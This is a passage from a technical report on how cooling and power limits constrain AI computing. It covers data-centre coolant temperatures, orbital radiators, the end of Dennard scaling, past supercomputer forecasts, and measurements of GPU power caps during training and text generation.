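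The largest saving comes from turning the chiller off. On a 35°C day, a dry cooler can bring coolant down from 55°C to 45°C without refrigeration. According to TechRadar, IBM cooled a prototype supercomputer at ETH Zurich with 60°C coolant 16 years before NVIDIA's announcement. NVIDIA, which sells the product, estimates that a 50-megawatt site can save more than $4 million a year in energy and water by moving to liquid cooling. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, such a site would spend up to $44 million a year on electricity, so the saving is about a tenth of the bill.

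Warmer coolant also reduces the temperature difference that the chip needs to shed heat. *ETCInfer* describes this trade-off in air-cooled rooms, where a higher room temperature saves cooling energy until GPUs start to throttle and jobs take longer. For room temperature, the engineering society ASHRAE suggests 27°C, Singapore recommends 28–32°C for one class of data centre, and the European Union's code of conduct allows up to 35°C. The software described in *ETCInfer* sets the room temperature and each GPU's clock speed together, and in tests it cut the combined energy use of GPUs and cooling by up to 33%.

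A chip's temperature is the outdoor temperature plus the rise at each step between the chip and the outdoor air. With the same heat load and fan speed, a dry cooler keeps its coolant a roughly fixed number of degrees above the outdoor air, so a day that is 10 degrees hotter makes the coolant and the chips about 10 degrees hotter. When the coolant would exceed its limit, the operator has to speed up the fans, start a chiller or slow the chips. Outlook Business' *Heatwaves Add New Risks to India's AI Data Centre Expansion; Here's How* (2026) reports temperatures above 40°C in both India and Europe that summer, which leaves less than 5 degrees between the air and NVIDIA's 45°C coolant. NVIDIA expects sites in some climates to need chillers for perhaps 1% of the year.

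Evaporation can cool water below the air temperature. Each kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules as it evaporates, so removing one megawatt of heat by evaporation alone takes 0.42 litres of water per second, or 13 million litres a year. NVIDIA gives about 2.6 million gallons (10 million litres) per megawatt for conventional cooling towers, which is plausible for a site that runs below full load and loses some heat directly to the air.

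Humidity limits how far evaporation can cool. The lowest temperature it can reach, the wet-bulb temperature, is about 19°C when the air is at 35°C with 20% relative humidity, but about 30°C at 70% humidity. A cooling tower that works well in Phoenix in June therefore cools much less in a humid coastal city at the same air temperature. Dry coolers use no water, but in hot, dry places they go without the extra cooling that evaporation provides.

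Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures the combined cost of cooling and other overheads:

PUE = total site power / computing power

*ETCInfer* attributes 55% of a typical data centre's energy to servers and 35% to cooling, which implies a PUE of 1.8. At that ratio, a 100-megawatt site has 55 megawatts for computing. Cutting PUE to 1.1 would raise this to 91 megawatts, allowing 65% more computing from the same grid connection. Further improvements could add at most another 10%, because PUE can't fall below 1.

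PUE can understate the gain from liquid cooling. Fans inside a server count as computing power, so removing them lowers both the site's total power and the computing power it is divided by. PUE may therefore barely change, or even rise, although the site uses less electricity. A developer that has already moved to chiller-free liquid cooling has made most of this gain, so extrapolating a trend that includes the move will overstate future gains.

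### When cooling stops

A dense rack heats up quickly if its cooling fails. If a 100-kilowatt rack is cooled by 200 litres of water and nothing removes heat from that water, the water warms by 10 degrees in under a minute and a half. The chips then have to throttle or shut down.

In November 2025 a cooling failure stopped trading at CME Group, which runs some of the world's main futures markets. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025), drawing on a confidential analysis of the causes, reports that CyrusOne, the owner of the data centre near Chicago, first warned clients of problems at 4:19 a.m. local time on 27 November. That evening CME told clients that its markets had halted (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). Trading stayed down for more than 10 hours. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports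 the company's explanation that staff and contractors hadn't followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, which overloaded the cooling system and let temperatures rise. The cold outdoor air was favourable for cooling, so the failure lay in how people ran the plant.

Cloud companies had similar trouble in 2026. CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* describes a cooling failure at an Amazon data centre in northern Virginia, where overheating led to a loss of power. Amazon's status messages, reposted by IsDown (2026), show the trouble began at 4:20 p.m. Pacific time on 7 May and engineers were still adding cooling capacity almost twelve hours later. In July a fault in the Dutch grid cut power to part of a Google data centre and stopped its cooling, according to ServerNews' *Зона недоступности*. Google shut down servers to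 protect them, and the disruption lasted 14 hours and 55 minutes.

Such outages hardly matter to a forecast of a year's computing. Fifteen hours is 0.17% of a year, and even one outage of that length every month would reduce the year's computing by only 2%, plus any work that the interrupted jobs had to repeat.

### Orbit, where heat can leave only by radiation

Several companies want to put data centres in orbit, where solar power is almost continuous and needs no grid connection. A satellite has no air or water outside to carry heat away, so it has to radiate the heat as infrared light. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that each square metre of surface emits:

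power per square metre = ε × σ × T⁴

Here σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and ε is the emissivity, the fraction of the physical maximum that the surface emits. At 300 kelvin (27°C) and an emissivity of 0.9, each face emits about 410 watts per square metre. A flat panel radiating from both faces emits about 830 watts per square metre, so radiating a megawatt takes about 1,200 square metres of panel.

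Hotter radiators can be much smaller, because a radiator face at 350 kelvin emits 85% more heat than one at 300. But 350 kelvin is 77°C, and the chips have to be hotter still for heat to flow to the radiator. Radiators also absorb direct sunlight, sunlight reflected by the Earth, and the Earth's own infrared. Turyshev calculates that the area has to grow by 25% if absorbed heat equals 20% of what the radiator emits, and by 67% if it equals 40%. His base case, which allows for absorbed heat and a satellite's other loads, needs 2,500 square metres of radiating surface per megawatt of computing.

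SpaceX has the most ambitious current proposal, a network of up to a million satellites called Starmind. Free Press Journal's *How Will SpaceX's AI Data Centres Work In Space?* reports that the US Federal Communications Commission has authorised it. The first satellite design, AI1, would carry a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, draw 175 kilowatts on average and 250 at peak, and have 160 square metres of liquid-cooled radiators. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing* describes an earlier version that would draw 120 kilowatts on average and have up to 110 square metres of radiators. At average power, both versions would have to shed about 1,090 watts per square metre of radiator.

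To radiate 175 kilowatts at 300 kelvin, AI1 would need about 210 square metres of two-sided panel, so its radiators have to run hotter. If 160 square metres is the area of the panels and both faces radiate, they would average 49°C, and reach 79°C if the satellite sustained its peak load. If 160 square metres is the total radiating surface, the temperatures would be 109°C and 145°C, too hot for ordinary processors, so the design works only under the first interpretation. The solar array supplies only 210 kilowatts, so the satellite could sustain its peak load only while its batteries lasted.

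If the radiators absorb a fifth as much heat as they emit, their average temperature rises from 49°C to 67°C. That is 23 degrees below a chip junction limit of 90°C, about half the gap with NVIDIA's 45°C coolant on the ground. SpaceX would need better cold plates or would have to run the chips at lower power.

The weight limit is harder to meet than the area limit. SpaceX's *STARMIND* page, which still gives the earlier power figures, lists 70 kilowatts per ton, so the whole satellite would weigh about two tons. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* puts the International Space Station's radiators at about 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, radiators for 120 kilowatts would weigh nine tons. Forethought thinks carbon-fibre panels could achieve 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the weight to between 0.3 and 0.7 tons, but nobody has yet deployed such radiators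 at the scale needed. Turyshev expects a complete satellite to weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, while SpaceX's figure implies 14.

The weight determines the cost. Turyshev assumes that a data centre on the ground costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, without its chips. A satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt would match that if building and launching it cost a total of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. A Falcon 9 launch currently costs about $3,400 per kilogram, which is 3.4 to 13.5 times as much. At SpaceX's lighter figure of 14 kilograms per kilowatt, the total could rise to between $700 and $2,800 per kilogram, still less than Falcon 9 costs for the launch alone. The proposal therefore depends on SpaceX's larger Starship rocket making launches far cheaper.

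Other designs avoid a separate hot radiator. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes small nodes that each shed about 2 kilowatts through a radiator of 2 by 3 metres, with electronics at about 80°C. This is a generous allowance of 3,000 square metres per megawatt. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) spreads the chips across the back of the solar panels. A solar panel already has to radiate the sunlight it doesn't convert to electricity, and chips on its back turn the electricity into heat in the same place. A panel that absorbs 90% of the sunlight and radiates from both faces therefore settles at about 58°C, which is cool enough for a processor, and this temperature doesn't depend on how much of the energy passes through the chips.

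The astrophysicist Adam Becker, quoted in Free Press Journal, objects that a vacuum traps heat like a thermos and that there are "basic physical limits" on shedding it. He is right that radiation sets a minimum area for a given temperature, but it doesn't limit total power, because an operator can add panels or satellites. SpaceX says that its satellites would cut the power used for cooling tenfold. This is plausible because their cooling needs only pumps, though the radiators add weight.

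### What physics fixes and what money can buy

An operator can't change the temperature differences needed to move heat, the heat that a litre of water can carry, the wet-bulb temperature or the T⁴ law of radiation. These limit how small, dense or warm the equipment can be, but none caps the total power of a site. Twice as many racks need twice as much pipe and twice as many dry coolers. On the ground, the pipe and coolers cost little compared with the accelerators, so heat removal is no reason to cap a forecast of total computing.

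Cooling can lower a forecast's starting level because it takes up part of the total power needed per accelerator. Cutting PUE from 1.8 to its minimum of 1 would less than double the computing per unit of site power, and a developer can make that gain only once. In orbit, cooling costs much more because of the radiators' weight, but that cost falls as launch prices drop and the panels get lighter.

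Density is the exception, because a forecast that relies on stacking more and more layers of circuits in one package has to assume that each layer uses less power or that manufacturers learn to run coolant between the layers. Without either, stacking can still shorten wires and save energy, but it can't multiply the power a package can use for computation.

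## The record: earlier hardware forecasts that met a power limit

Several forecasts of computing speed have been wrong about the effect of heat. Around 2000 the chip industry expected clock rates to keep doubling, but heat ended the doubling within about five years. Total computing speed kept rising after that, although some engineers had expected it to stall too.

### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published a recipe for shrinking transistors. In each generation, designers cut a transistor's dimensions by 30% and its voltage by the same proportion. Its capacitance also falls by 30%, and it can switch about 1.4 times as fast. The formula for dynamic power then gives the new power per transistor as a fraction of the old:

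0.7 (capacitance) × 0.7² (voltage squared) × 1.4 (frequency) ≈ 0.5

Under Dennard scaling, each new generation of transistors used half as much power and took up half as much area, so power per square centimetre stayed the same. A chip of a given size could therefore hold twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, without using more power.

The recipe depends on lowering the voltage. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold, so designers who lowered the supply voltage had to lower the threshold too. But at room temperature, a transistor's leakage grows tenfold for every 60 to 90 millivolts by which the threshold is lowered. Cutting a threshold of 0.4 volts by 30% would multiply leakage by 20 to 100. This sensitivity comes from the random thermal motion of electrons, so it doesn't diminish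 as transistors shrink.

By about 2005 leakage made up a substantial part of a chip's power, and designers could no longer lower the threshold voltage. With the voltage fixed, a smaller and faster transistor uses about as much power as the one it replaces (0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 1), so fitting twice as many in the same area doubles the power. In May 2004 Intel cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, and many engineers treat that decision as the end of the race for higher clock rates.

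### Forecasts of 10 and 30 gigahertz

Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's architecture chief, predicted in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001) that the microprocessor of 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz and perform more than a trillion operations per second. He had decades of data to draw on. The number of transistors on Intel's leading chips had doubled every 1.96 years, and their clock rates had risen 50-fold in ten years.

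Gelsinger's transistor forecast was too low, since Intel's largest server chips of 2010 had more than two billion transistors. His clock speed forecast was 7 to 10 times too high. Most microprocessors' clock speeds peaked at about 3 GHz around 2006, according to *The Tops in Flops* (Kogge, 2011). General-purpose processors of 2011 performed about 100 billion operations per second, a tenth of his forecast. Graphics chips came closer. Kogge lists 1.8 trillion operations per second for the one in Sony's PlayStation 3 of 2006, but that is a peak figure for graphics arithmetic, which is less precise than the 64-bit arithmetic of supercomputers.

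In a similar forecast in 1989, Intel's engineers had expected the chip of 2000 to have 50 million transistors and run at more than 250 MHz. The Pentium 4 of that year had 42 million and ran at 1,500 MHz. Extrapolation predicted the number of transistors to within a factor of about two in both forecasts, but the predicted clock rate was too low by a factor of six in the 1989 forecast and too high by a factor of seven to ten in the later one.

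In the same paper, Gelsinger calculated that power would become "prohibitively large for any practical application" if the trends continued. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reported his warning that, without a change of design, chips would match the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and the sun's surface by 2015. He proposed putting several processors on one chip, adding special-purpose circuits and enlarging the on-chip memory, and chipmakers later did all three. The paper was right about the limit and the remedies, but its headline clock rate did not account for either.

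A shorter-range forecast failed sooner. AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*, published when the 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 was new, lists Intel's expectations for 2005: 400 million transistors, 10 GHz and less than 1 volt. Intel also expected these chips to use much less power than the Pentium 4, which ran at 1.7 volts. The power formula gives a different answer:

9.5 (transistors) × 0.39 (capacitance of each) × 0.35 (voltage squared) × 6.7 (frequency) ≈ 8.6

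Even at 1 volt, the new chip would have used more than eight times as much power if the same share of its circuits switched in each cycle. If all the additional transistors had been memory, which Gelsinger says uses about a tenth as much power as logic, total power would still have risen by about two thirds, not counting leakage. The voltage forecast also failed, as Kogge still gave the usual chip voltage as about 1 volt in 2011.

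### Why two slow processors beat one fast one

Adding processors takes less power than raising the clock speed. When power rises with the cube of frequency, a processor running at 80% of its top clock speed uses 51% of its full power. Two such processors use about as much power as one at full speed but do 1.6 times as much work, if the software can split the job between them.

Complex processors also use their area poorly. Gelsinger cites Pollack's rule, his colleague Fred Pollack's observation that a new design with twice the area delivered only 1.4 times the performance. Two copies of the old design in the same area can deliver almost twice the performance on work that can be split between them. A program that must run its steps one after another gains nothing from the second copy, so the end of rising clock rates hurt ordinary software much more than it hurt scientific simulation, graphics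 and, later, machine learning.

### Dark silicon

Putting more processors on each chip didn't fully solve the heat problem. Transistors kept shrinking faster than their power use fell, so a chip could have more circuits than its power limit allowed it to run. The part of a chip that can't be switched on at its normal voltage without exceeding that limit is called dark silicon.

A simplified calculation shows why the dark part should grow. If voltage and clock rate stay fixed, each generation doubles the number of transistors in a given area and cuts the power each one uses by 30%, so running the whole chip takes about 1.4 times as much power. A future 8-nanometre chip would be five generations after the 45-nanometre chips of 2008, and running all of it would take 5.7 times as much power. An unchanged power limit would cover only 18% of what the chip needed. If engineers could cut the voltage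 by 10% in each generation, the limit would cover 51%.

In 2011 several research groups projected that 50 to 80% of an 8-nanometre chip might be dark, or powered off, depending on its design, cooling and workload. The best-known study, by Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues, combined three models. The first projected the size, speed and power of future transistors, using industry projections and a more cautious alternative. The second used measurements of more than 150 processors to find the best performance a single core could deliver for a given area or power. The third calculated how fast CPU-like and GPU-like chips with many such cores could run a set of parallel programs. The study found that 21% of a fixed-size chip would have to be off at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8. Performance on those programs would rise only 7.9-fold by 2024, compared with 32-fold if it doubled in each of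 the five chip generations.

The projection was right that power would limit chips more than the number of transistors would. Its percentages are harder to judge, because designers can run a whole chip slowly instead of running half of it fast. A dual-core desktop processor of 2008 ran about 400 million transistors on 65 watts, or 6 million per watt. The H100 runs 80 billion on 700 watts, or 114 million per watt, 18 times as many. Five shrinks in transistor size at constant voltage and clock speed account for a factor of 5.7, and slower clocks and lower voltages probably explain most of the rest.

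Chipmakers also raised the power limit. The desktop processor measured about one square centimetre and produced about 65 watts of heat. An H100 is about eight times as large and produces 86 watts per square centimetre. It uses over ten times as much power, mainly because it is larger.

Specialised circuits suit a chip with limited power, because they need power only when a program uses them and do their task far more efficiently than a general-purpose core. By 2011 a phone's main chip might have 10 to 20 of them, for jobs such as video and encryption. Accelerators go further and devote much of their area to the multiplications that AI needs.

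The 7.9-fold gain forecast by Esmaeilzadeh's group was too low for supercomputers running Linpack, a test that solves a large set of linear equations. *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (Kogge and Dally, 2022) found that the energy the fastest supercomputers used per operation fell more than 100-fold between 2008 and 2022, so a machine with a fixed power budget could run more than 100 times as fast. Linpack keeps nearly all the arithmetic units busy, whereas the 7.9-fold forecast was an average over ordinary parallel programs, so a forecaster has to know which kind of program the target resembles.

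### Koomey's trend

Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, and his colleagues reported in 2010 that computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century. In 2016 Koomey and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data and found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. Koomey described the change as a drop from a 100-fold gain per decade to a 16-fold gain, which corresponds to doubling times of 1.5 and 2.5 years. The measured doubling times give gains of 83-fold and 14-fold.

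Dennard scaling explains much of the change. The energy of one switching event is proportional to CV², so each Dennard generation cut it to about a third. With a new generation every two years, smaller transistors alone would double efficiency every 1.3 years. At a fixed voltage, each generation cuts the energy by only 30%, so doubling efficiency takes about four years. Efficiency has doubled faster than that since 2000, so part of the gain must have come from better design.

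From the H100 to Rubin, the peak efficiency of NVIDIA's accelerators on 8-bit numbers rose at close to Koomey's later rate. On 16-bit numbers, efficiency rose so slowly that it would take 6 to 15 years to double.

### The exascale study

The most detailed forecast of a power limit was about the first exaflop computer, which would perform 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second. In 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame to lead a study of whether engineers could build one by 2015. The fastest computers were then approaching a petaflop, a thousandth of that speed.

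DARPA wanted the machine to use no more than 20 megawatts and fit in 500 racks. *Frontier* (2023), a paper on the computer that eventually reached the goal, explains that the power limit came from a budget. A supercomputer cost about $100 million and lasted five years, which works out to $20 million a year. A megawatt of electricity cost about $1 million a year, so above 20 megawatts the electricity would cost more than the machine.

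Twenty megawatts shared among 10¹⁸ operations per second leaves 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each. According to Kogge, arithmetic circuits alone used about 70 picojoules at the time. The study group expected that to fall to 5 to 10 picojoules within a decade, but moving data takes far more energy than arithmetic. Each operation takes in two 64-bit numbers and produces a third, so almost 200 bits must travel to and from memory, often several times. With a conventional design, the group expected a total of 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation in 2015, so the machine would draw 1 to 10 gigawatts.

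William Dally, then at Stanford, designed a computer from scratch. Each chip would have 742 simple cores running at 1.5 GHz on only 0.5 volts, with memory chips attached directly to it. The full machine would need 583 racks, about 224,000 processor chips and 67 megawatts. The power estimate was optimistic because it assumed that programs would rarely fetch data from distant memory. Kogge mentions a later study that put the power needed nearer 500 megawatts.

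The group's September 2008 report concluded that current trends were "insufficient" to reach exascale within five to ten years, as quoted in Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*. Kogge (2009) told a conference that an evolutionary path would reach exascale around 2020 at best, and in 2011 he wrote that such a machine might not be possible in the foreseeable future. In 2010 *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* assumed delivery in 2018, still within 20 megawatts. By 2014 Villa, Johnson and colleagues at NVIDIA gave the target as 2020 and estimated that energy efficiency would have to improve more than 20-fold.

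### Frontier

In 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached 1.1 exaflops on the Linpack test using 21.1 megawatts. That is 19 megawatts per exaflop, just inside DARPA's limit. It arrived seven years after DARPA's date and four years after the date Kogge and Dally get by extending the earlier trend in the speed of the fastest computers.

Frontier gets its speed from parallelism. Its 37,632 GPUs can together run about 530 million threads, or streams of instructions. Each thread performs two operations per cycle at a clock rate of about 1 GHz, a third of the rate that desktop chips had reached in 2006. The 2008 study had foreseen flat clock rates and nearly a billion operations in parallel. Kogge and Dally say it did not foresee how many arithmetic units a single instruction could control, or that engineers could cool 500-watt chips. Frontier therefore needs only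 a sixth as many processors as Dally's design, and it loses less energy sending data between them.

The study was less wrong about efficiency than its missed date suggests. In 2018 Summit, Frontier's predecessor at Oak Ridge, achieved 14.7 billion operations per joule, nearly matching the 14.9 billion of Dally's design. Kogge and Dally calculate that a Summit 6.7 times as large would have reached an exaflop using about 67 megawatts. Engineers could have reached an exaflop four years sooner if someone had paid for the larger machine and its electricity.

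Frontier also met a narrower goal than the study had set. The study group wanted a thousandfold increase in memory and data transfer as well as arithmetic, but memory already accounts for over a quarter of Frontier's cost. Since 2008, the leading machines' memory capacity per unit of speed has fallen by more than nine tenths, and their memory bandwidth per unit of speed by about two thirds. Kogge and Dally conclude that Frontier reached exascale for work dominated by arithmetic, but not for work limited by memory. The paper *Frontier* defends the result with scientific programs, many of which ran more than 50 times as fast as on earlier machines of about 20 petaflops.

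### Efficiency or more electricity

A supercomputer's speed is its power multiplied by its operations per joule, so the record can show which of the two supplied the growth.

| Machine | Year | Speed (FLOP/s) | Power | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | 1997 | 1.8 × 10¹² (peak) | 0.8 MW | 2.3 × 10⁶ |
| Jaguar | 2009 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ (peak) | 7 MW | 3.3 × 10⁸ |
| Summit | 2018 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 9.8 MW | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
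| Frontier | 2022 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 21.1 MW | 5.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| LineShine | 2026 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 42.2 MW | 5.2 × 10¹⁰ |

The figures for ASCI Red and Jaguar come from Kogge and from Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier*. They use peak speed, which overstates the performance of the two older machines.

From Jaguar to Frontier, speed rose about 480-fold while power tripled, so efficiency rose about 160-fold. In *Frontier Overview*, Papatheodore (2023) gives a similar 150-fold fall in energy per operation and credits much of it to Oak Ridge's adoption of GPUs in 2012. Over the 13 years between the two machines, efficiency doubled about every 1.8 years, much faster than Koomey's later trend. A one-time design change, such as a laboratory's move from CPUs to GPUs, can raise efficiency faster than the trend.

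LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, took first place on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in June 2026. It is twice as fast as Frontier and uses twice the power, so its efficiency is the same as Frontier's four years earlier. TOP500 notes that it uses only custom Chinese CPUs, so it is weak evidence about what the best accelerators can do. But it shows that a builder who can't improve efficiency can still gain speed by using more electricity. The 500 machines on that list reached a combined 18.74 exaflops, up from 14.99 six months earlier, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

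### What the misses mean for a forecast

Clock rate was a poor quantity to extrapolate because it was only one way to increase computing speed, and designers stopped raising it when doing so required too much power. A forecast equating computing speed with clock rate would have predicted stagnation after 2006. Forecasts of total throughput were more accurate, though still too optimistic. Extending the trend from the first petaflop machine in 2008 put the first exaflop machine in 2018, but it arrived in 2022. The thousandfold increase is ten doublings, so the doubling time lengthened from about 1.0 to 1.4 years. A forecast should represent such a slowdown as a lower growth rate. A one-off deduction would have been too small for distant targets, and a ceiling at the speed that 20 megawatts could support in 2008 would have been too low by a factor of over 100.

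Similar forecasts already exist for the next thousandfold step, to a zettaflop (10²¹ FLOP/s). In a talk reported by The Next Platform, Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, assumed that supercomputer efficiency would keep doubling every 2.2 years and projected a zettaflop machine around 2035 that would use 500 megawatts. She called that impractical. Kogge and Dally are more pessimistic. They expect a 64-bit operation to need at least 2 to 3 picojoules for the arithmetic alone, which comes to at least 2 to 3 gigawatts across the whole machine. They suggest aiming instead for a thousandfold gain on particular applications, through shorter number formats and specialised hardware.

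The 20-megawatt limit reflected what governments would pay for a scientific instrument. Meta's 150-megawatt AI cluster has about seven times Frontier's power, and AI developers' power use is growing much faster than supercomputers' did. Forecasters should therefore treat a power budget as an assumption about what buyers will pay for, and check it as carefully as the trend in efficiency.

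## Experiments with power caps and hot processors

Researchers measure how much a power limit slows a processor by running the same program on it at several limits. They usually call a limit below the rated maximum a power cap. A cap can slow a program almost in proportion to the lost power if the processor is busy with arithmetic, but may have no effect if the processor is waiting for data from its memory.

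### Arithmetic and memory

*Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases on 16 NVIDIA H100s and 16 H200s. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but twice the memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory. The researchers set power caps from 200 to 700 watts and ran each test 50 times per GPU at every cap.

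One test multiplied large matrices and used all the power that each cap allowed. Raising the cap from 500 to 600 watts, and again to 700, sped up the multiplication by only about 10% each time. Cutting the cap from 700 to 500 watts therefore reduces power by 29% and speed by about 17%. A second test moved long lists of numbers through the chip with very little arithmetic. The H100 drew only about 350 watts at its full memory bandwidth, and it kept that bandwidth even under a 200-watt cap.

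A simple formula accounts for both results:

time per step ≈ the larger of (operations / arithmetic speed) and (bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

A power cap slows only the clock of the computing cores. The memory has a separate clock, which stayed the same at every cap in these tests. A program that spends its time waiting for memory therefore runs no slower until the cores become slow enough to delay it.

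Text generation usually belongs to the second group. According to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, an H200 GPU can perform 206 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. To generate one token for one user, the GPU has to read each two-byte parameter and use it for one multiplication and one addition. That is one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units can't exceed about 0.5% of their peak speed. If the GPU serves 32 users at once, it can use each parameter 32 times per reading, which raises the maximum to about 16%. In training, or when a model processes a long prompt, the GPU handles thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

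### Capping power during training

Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, measured how power caps affect real training jobs. They did 131 runs with four language models of 21 to 71 billion parameters, on 8 to 32 H200s, at caps from 200 to 700 watts. For each job, they divided the percentage of power saved by the percentage of speed lost and averaged the result over the caps. The averages ranged from 1.10 to 2.67, so the caps generally reduced power by a larger percentage than speed.

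| Kind of training | Median ratio of power saved to speed lost | Speed lost if GPU power falls 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Dense models | 1.27 | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts models, trained from scratch | 1.43 | 21% |
| Mixture-of-experts models, fine-tuned | 2.10 | 14% |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. The mixture-of-experts jobs kept the memory busier relative to the arithmetic units, so they lost less speed than the dense jobs when the cores slowed.

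The last column assumes that a job's average ratio applies to a 30% cut. This probably overstates the loss, because the average includes very low caps, where each lost watt reduces speed more. The matrix test of Ujeniya and colleagues lost only 17% of its speed after a cut of almost the same size. Both losses are larger than the 11% that a GPU would lose if its power rose with the cube of its frequency. One reason is that the memory's clock doesn't fall, so most of the cut has to come from the cores.

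All the authors work for Emerald AI, a company that helps data centres adjust their power use, so they have an interest in showing that caps slow computing very little. The study also measures only GPU power. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that CPUs, fans and other parts used 41 to 45% of the energy in a two-GPU server, and that a GPU cap changed this use only modestly. In such a server, cutting GPU power by 30% would cut total power by only about 17%, so a dense training job that slowed by 24% would do less work per joule than it would without the cap. In servers with eight GPUs, other parts probably use a smaller share of the energy, so the same cap would cut total power by a larger percentage.

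### Capping power during text generation

*The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* tested one H200 GPU with five language models of about 4 billion parameters each. It varied the power cap from 280 to 700 watts, the number of requests from 1 to 32, and the output length from about 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. With a single request of up to 32,000 tokens, or with up to 32 requests of about 1,000 tokens each, the GPU drew only 147 to 292 watts. No cap changed its speed by as much as 3%, mostly because it usually drew less than even the lowest cap.

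A power cap did slow the GPU when it generated long answers to many requests at once. Most language models store a record of every earlier token and read it for each new one, so each step takes more work as the answer grows. Power use approached 700 watts in these runs, and a 280-watt cap cut speed by up to 44%. The speed lost relative to the power saved was roughly the same as in dense training. The same cap did not slow a model whose record has a fixed size.

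The researchers also lowered the GPU's core clock directly. At 780 MHz, about 40% of the highest setting, the models used 21 to 32% less energy to generate outputs of about 1,000 tokens and usually ran about 1% slower. Much of the power that the GPU normally draws during generation therefore adds almost nothing to its speed.

These results depend on the software. The researchers used a mode that sends each small task to the GPU separately, which left the GPU idle more than half the time for outputs of about 1,000 tokens. Software that removes these gaps would raise the power draw and bring it closer to the cap, which the researchers also expect but did not test. The study shares two authors with that of Ujeniya and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.

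Luo and colleagues found a much more sudden loss on newer hardware. They ran a 27-billion-parameter language model on two NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, which can draw up to 600 watts each. When the model solved mathematics problems one at a time, each GPU drew about 420 watts and the pair produced about 48 tokens per second. A 400-watt cap left the speed unchanged, but a 300-watt cap cut it 3.1-fold, to about 15 tokens per second. Energy per token rose 2.5-fold because the rest of the server kept drawing power while each token took longer to produce.

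The H200 tests suggest an explanation for this sharp drop. An H200's memory draws about 220 watts at full bandwidth. A 400-watt cap then leaves 180 watts for the rest of the chip, and a 300-watt cap leaves only 80, so lowering the cap by a quarter cuts the remaining power by more than half. Ujeniya and colleagues saw H200 bandwidth fall at caps of 300 watts and below. At a 200-watt cap, the clock fell as low as 345 MHz, from a normal maximum of 1,980 MHz, and the GPU still drew about 250 watts. Blackwell's RTX PRO cards use a different kind of memory, which may draw a different share of their power.

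The same 300-watt cap worked better when Luo and colleagues sent the server four requests per second. The server used slightly less energy per token than at 400 watts (1.17 joules instead of 1.22) because power fell more than speed did. One possible reason is that a slower server collects more requests in each batch, so each reading of the parameters serves more requests. Their result shows that the penalty from a cap can rise suddenly, but they tested only one server and one model, and other chips may reach that point at a different power.

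### Hot processors in a training cluster

Heat can slow a processor even when it has enough electricity. In *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training*, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology trained models of 30 to 175 billion parameters on three clusters, one with 32 H200s, one with 64 H100s, and one with 32 AMD MI250 processors, which AMD packages in pairs. They varied how they divided each model among the GPUs, how much data the GPUs processed at a time, and whether the GPUs communicated while calculating.

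Fans in the NVIDIA servers blow air from front to back, so the rear GPUs receive air that the front ones have already warmed. The rear GPUs ran up to 27% hotter and throttled more. That percentage depends on the temperature scale. In Celsius, 27% would be about 16 degrees if the front GPUs were at 60°C. In the AMD cluster, two processors in the same package differed by 5 to 10 degrees. The paper's map of throttling shows which GPUs slowed down most but not how much speed they lost, because it scales each row from 0 to 1.

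The researchers then tried giving hot GPUs less work. They trained each model as a pipeline, in which groups of GPUs called stages each handle some of the model's layers and pass their results to the next stage. The pipeline can run only as fast as its slowest stage. The researchers put hot and cool GPUs in separate stages and gave the cool ones the early stages, which usually have more work. This raised efficiency by up to 2%.

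Moving one layer from each hot stage to a cool one raised efficiency by 4% for Llama 3 70B. The same change lowered efficiency by 7% for GPT-3 175B, although it shrank the temperature gap by 17%. The researchers had divided Llama's 80 layers equally among four stages, so the change left 19 layers in each hot stage and 21 in each cool one, instead of 20. GPT-3 has 96 layers in eight stages, so its stages went from 12 layers each to 11 in hot stages and 13 in cool ones.

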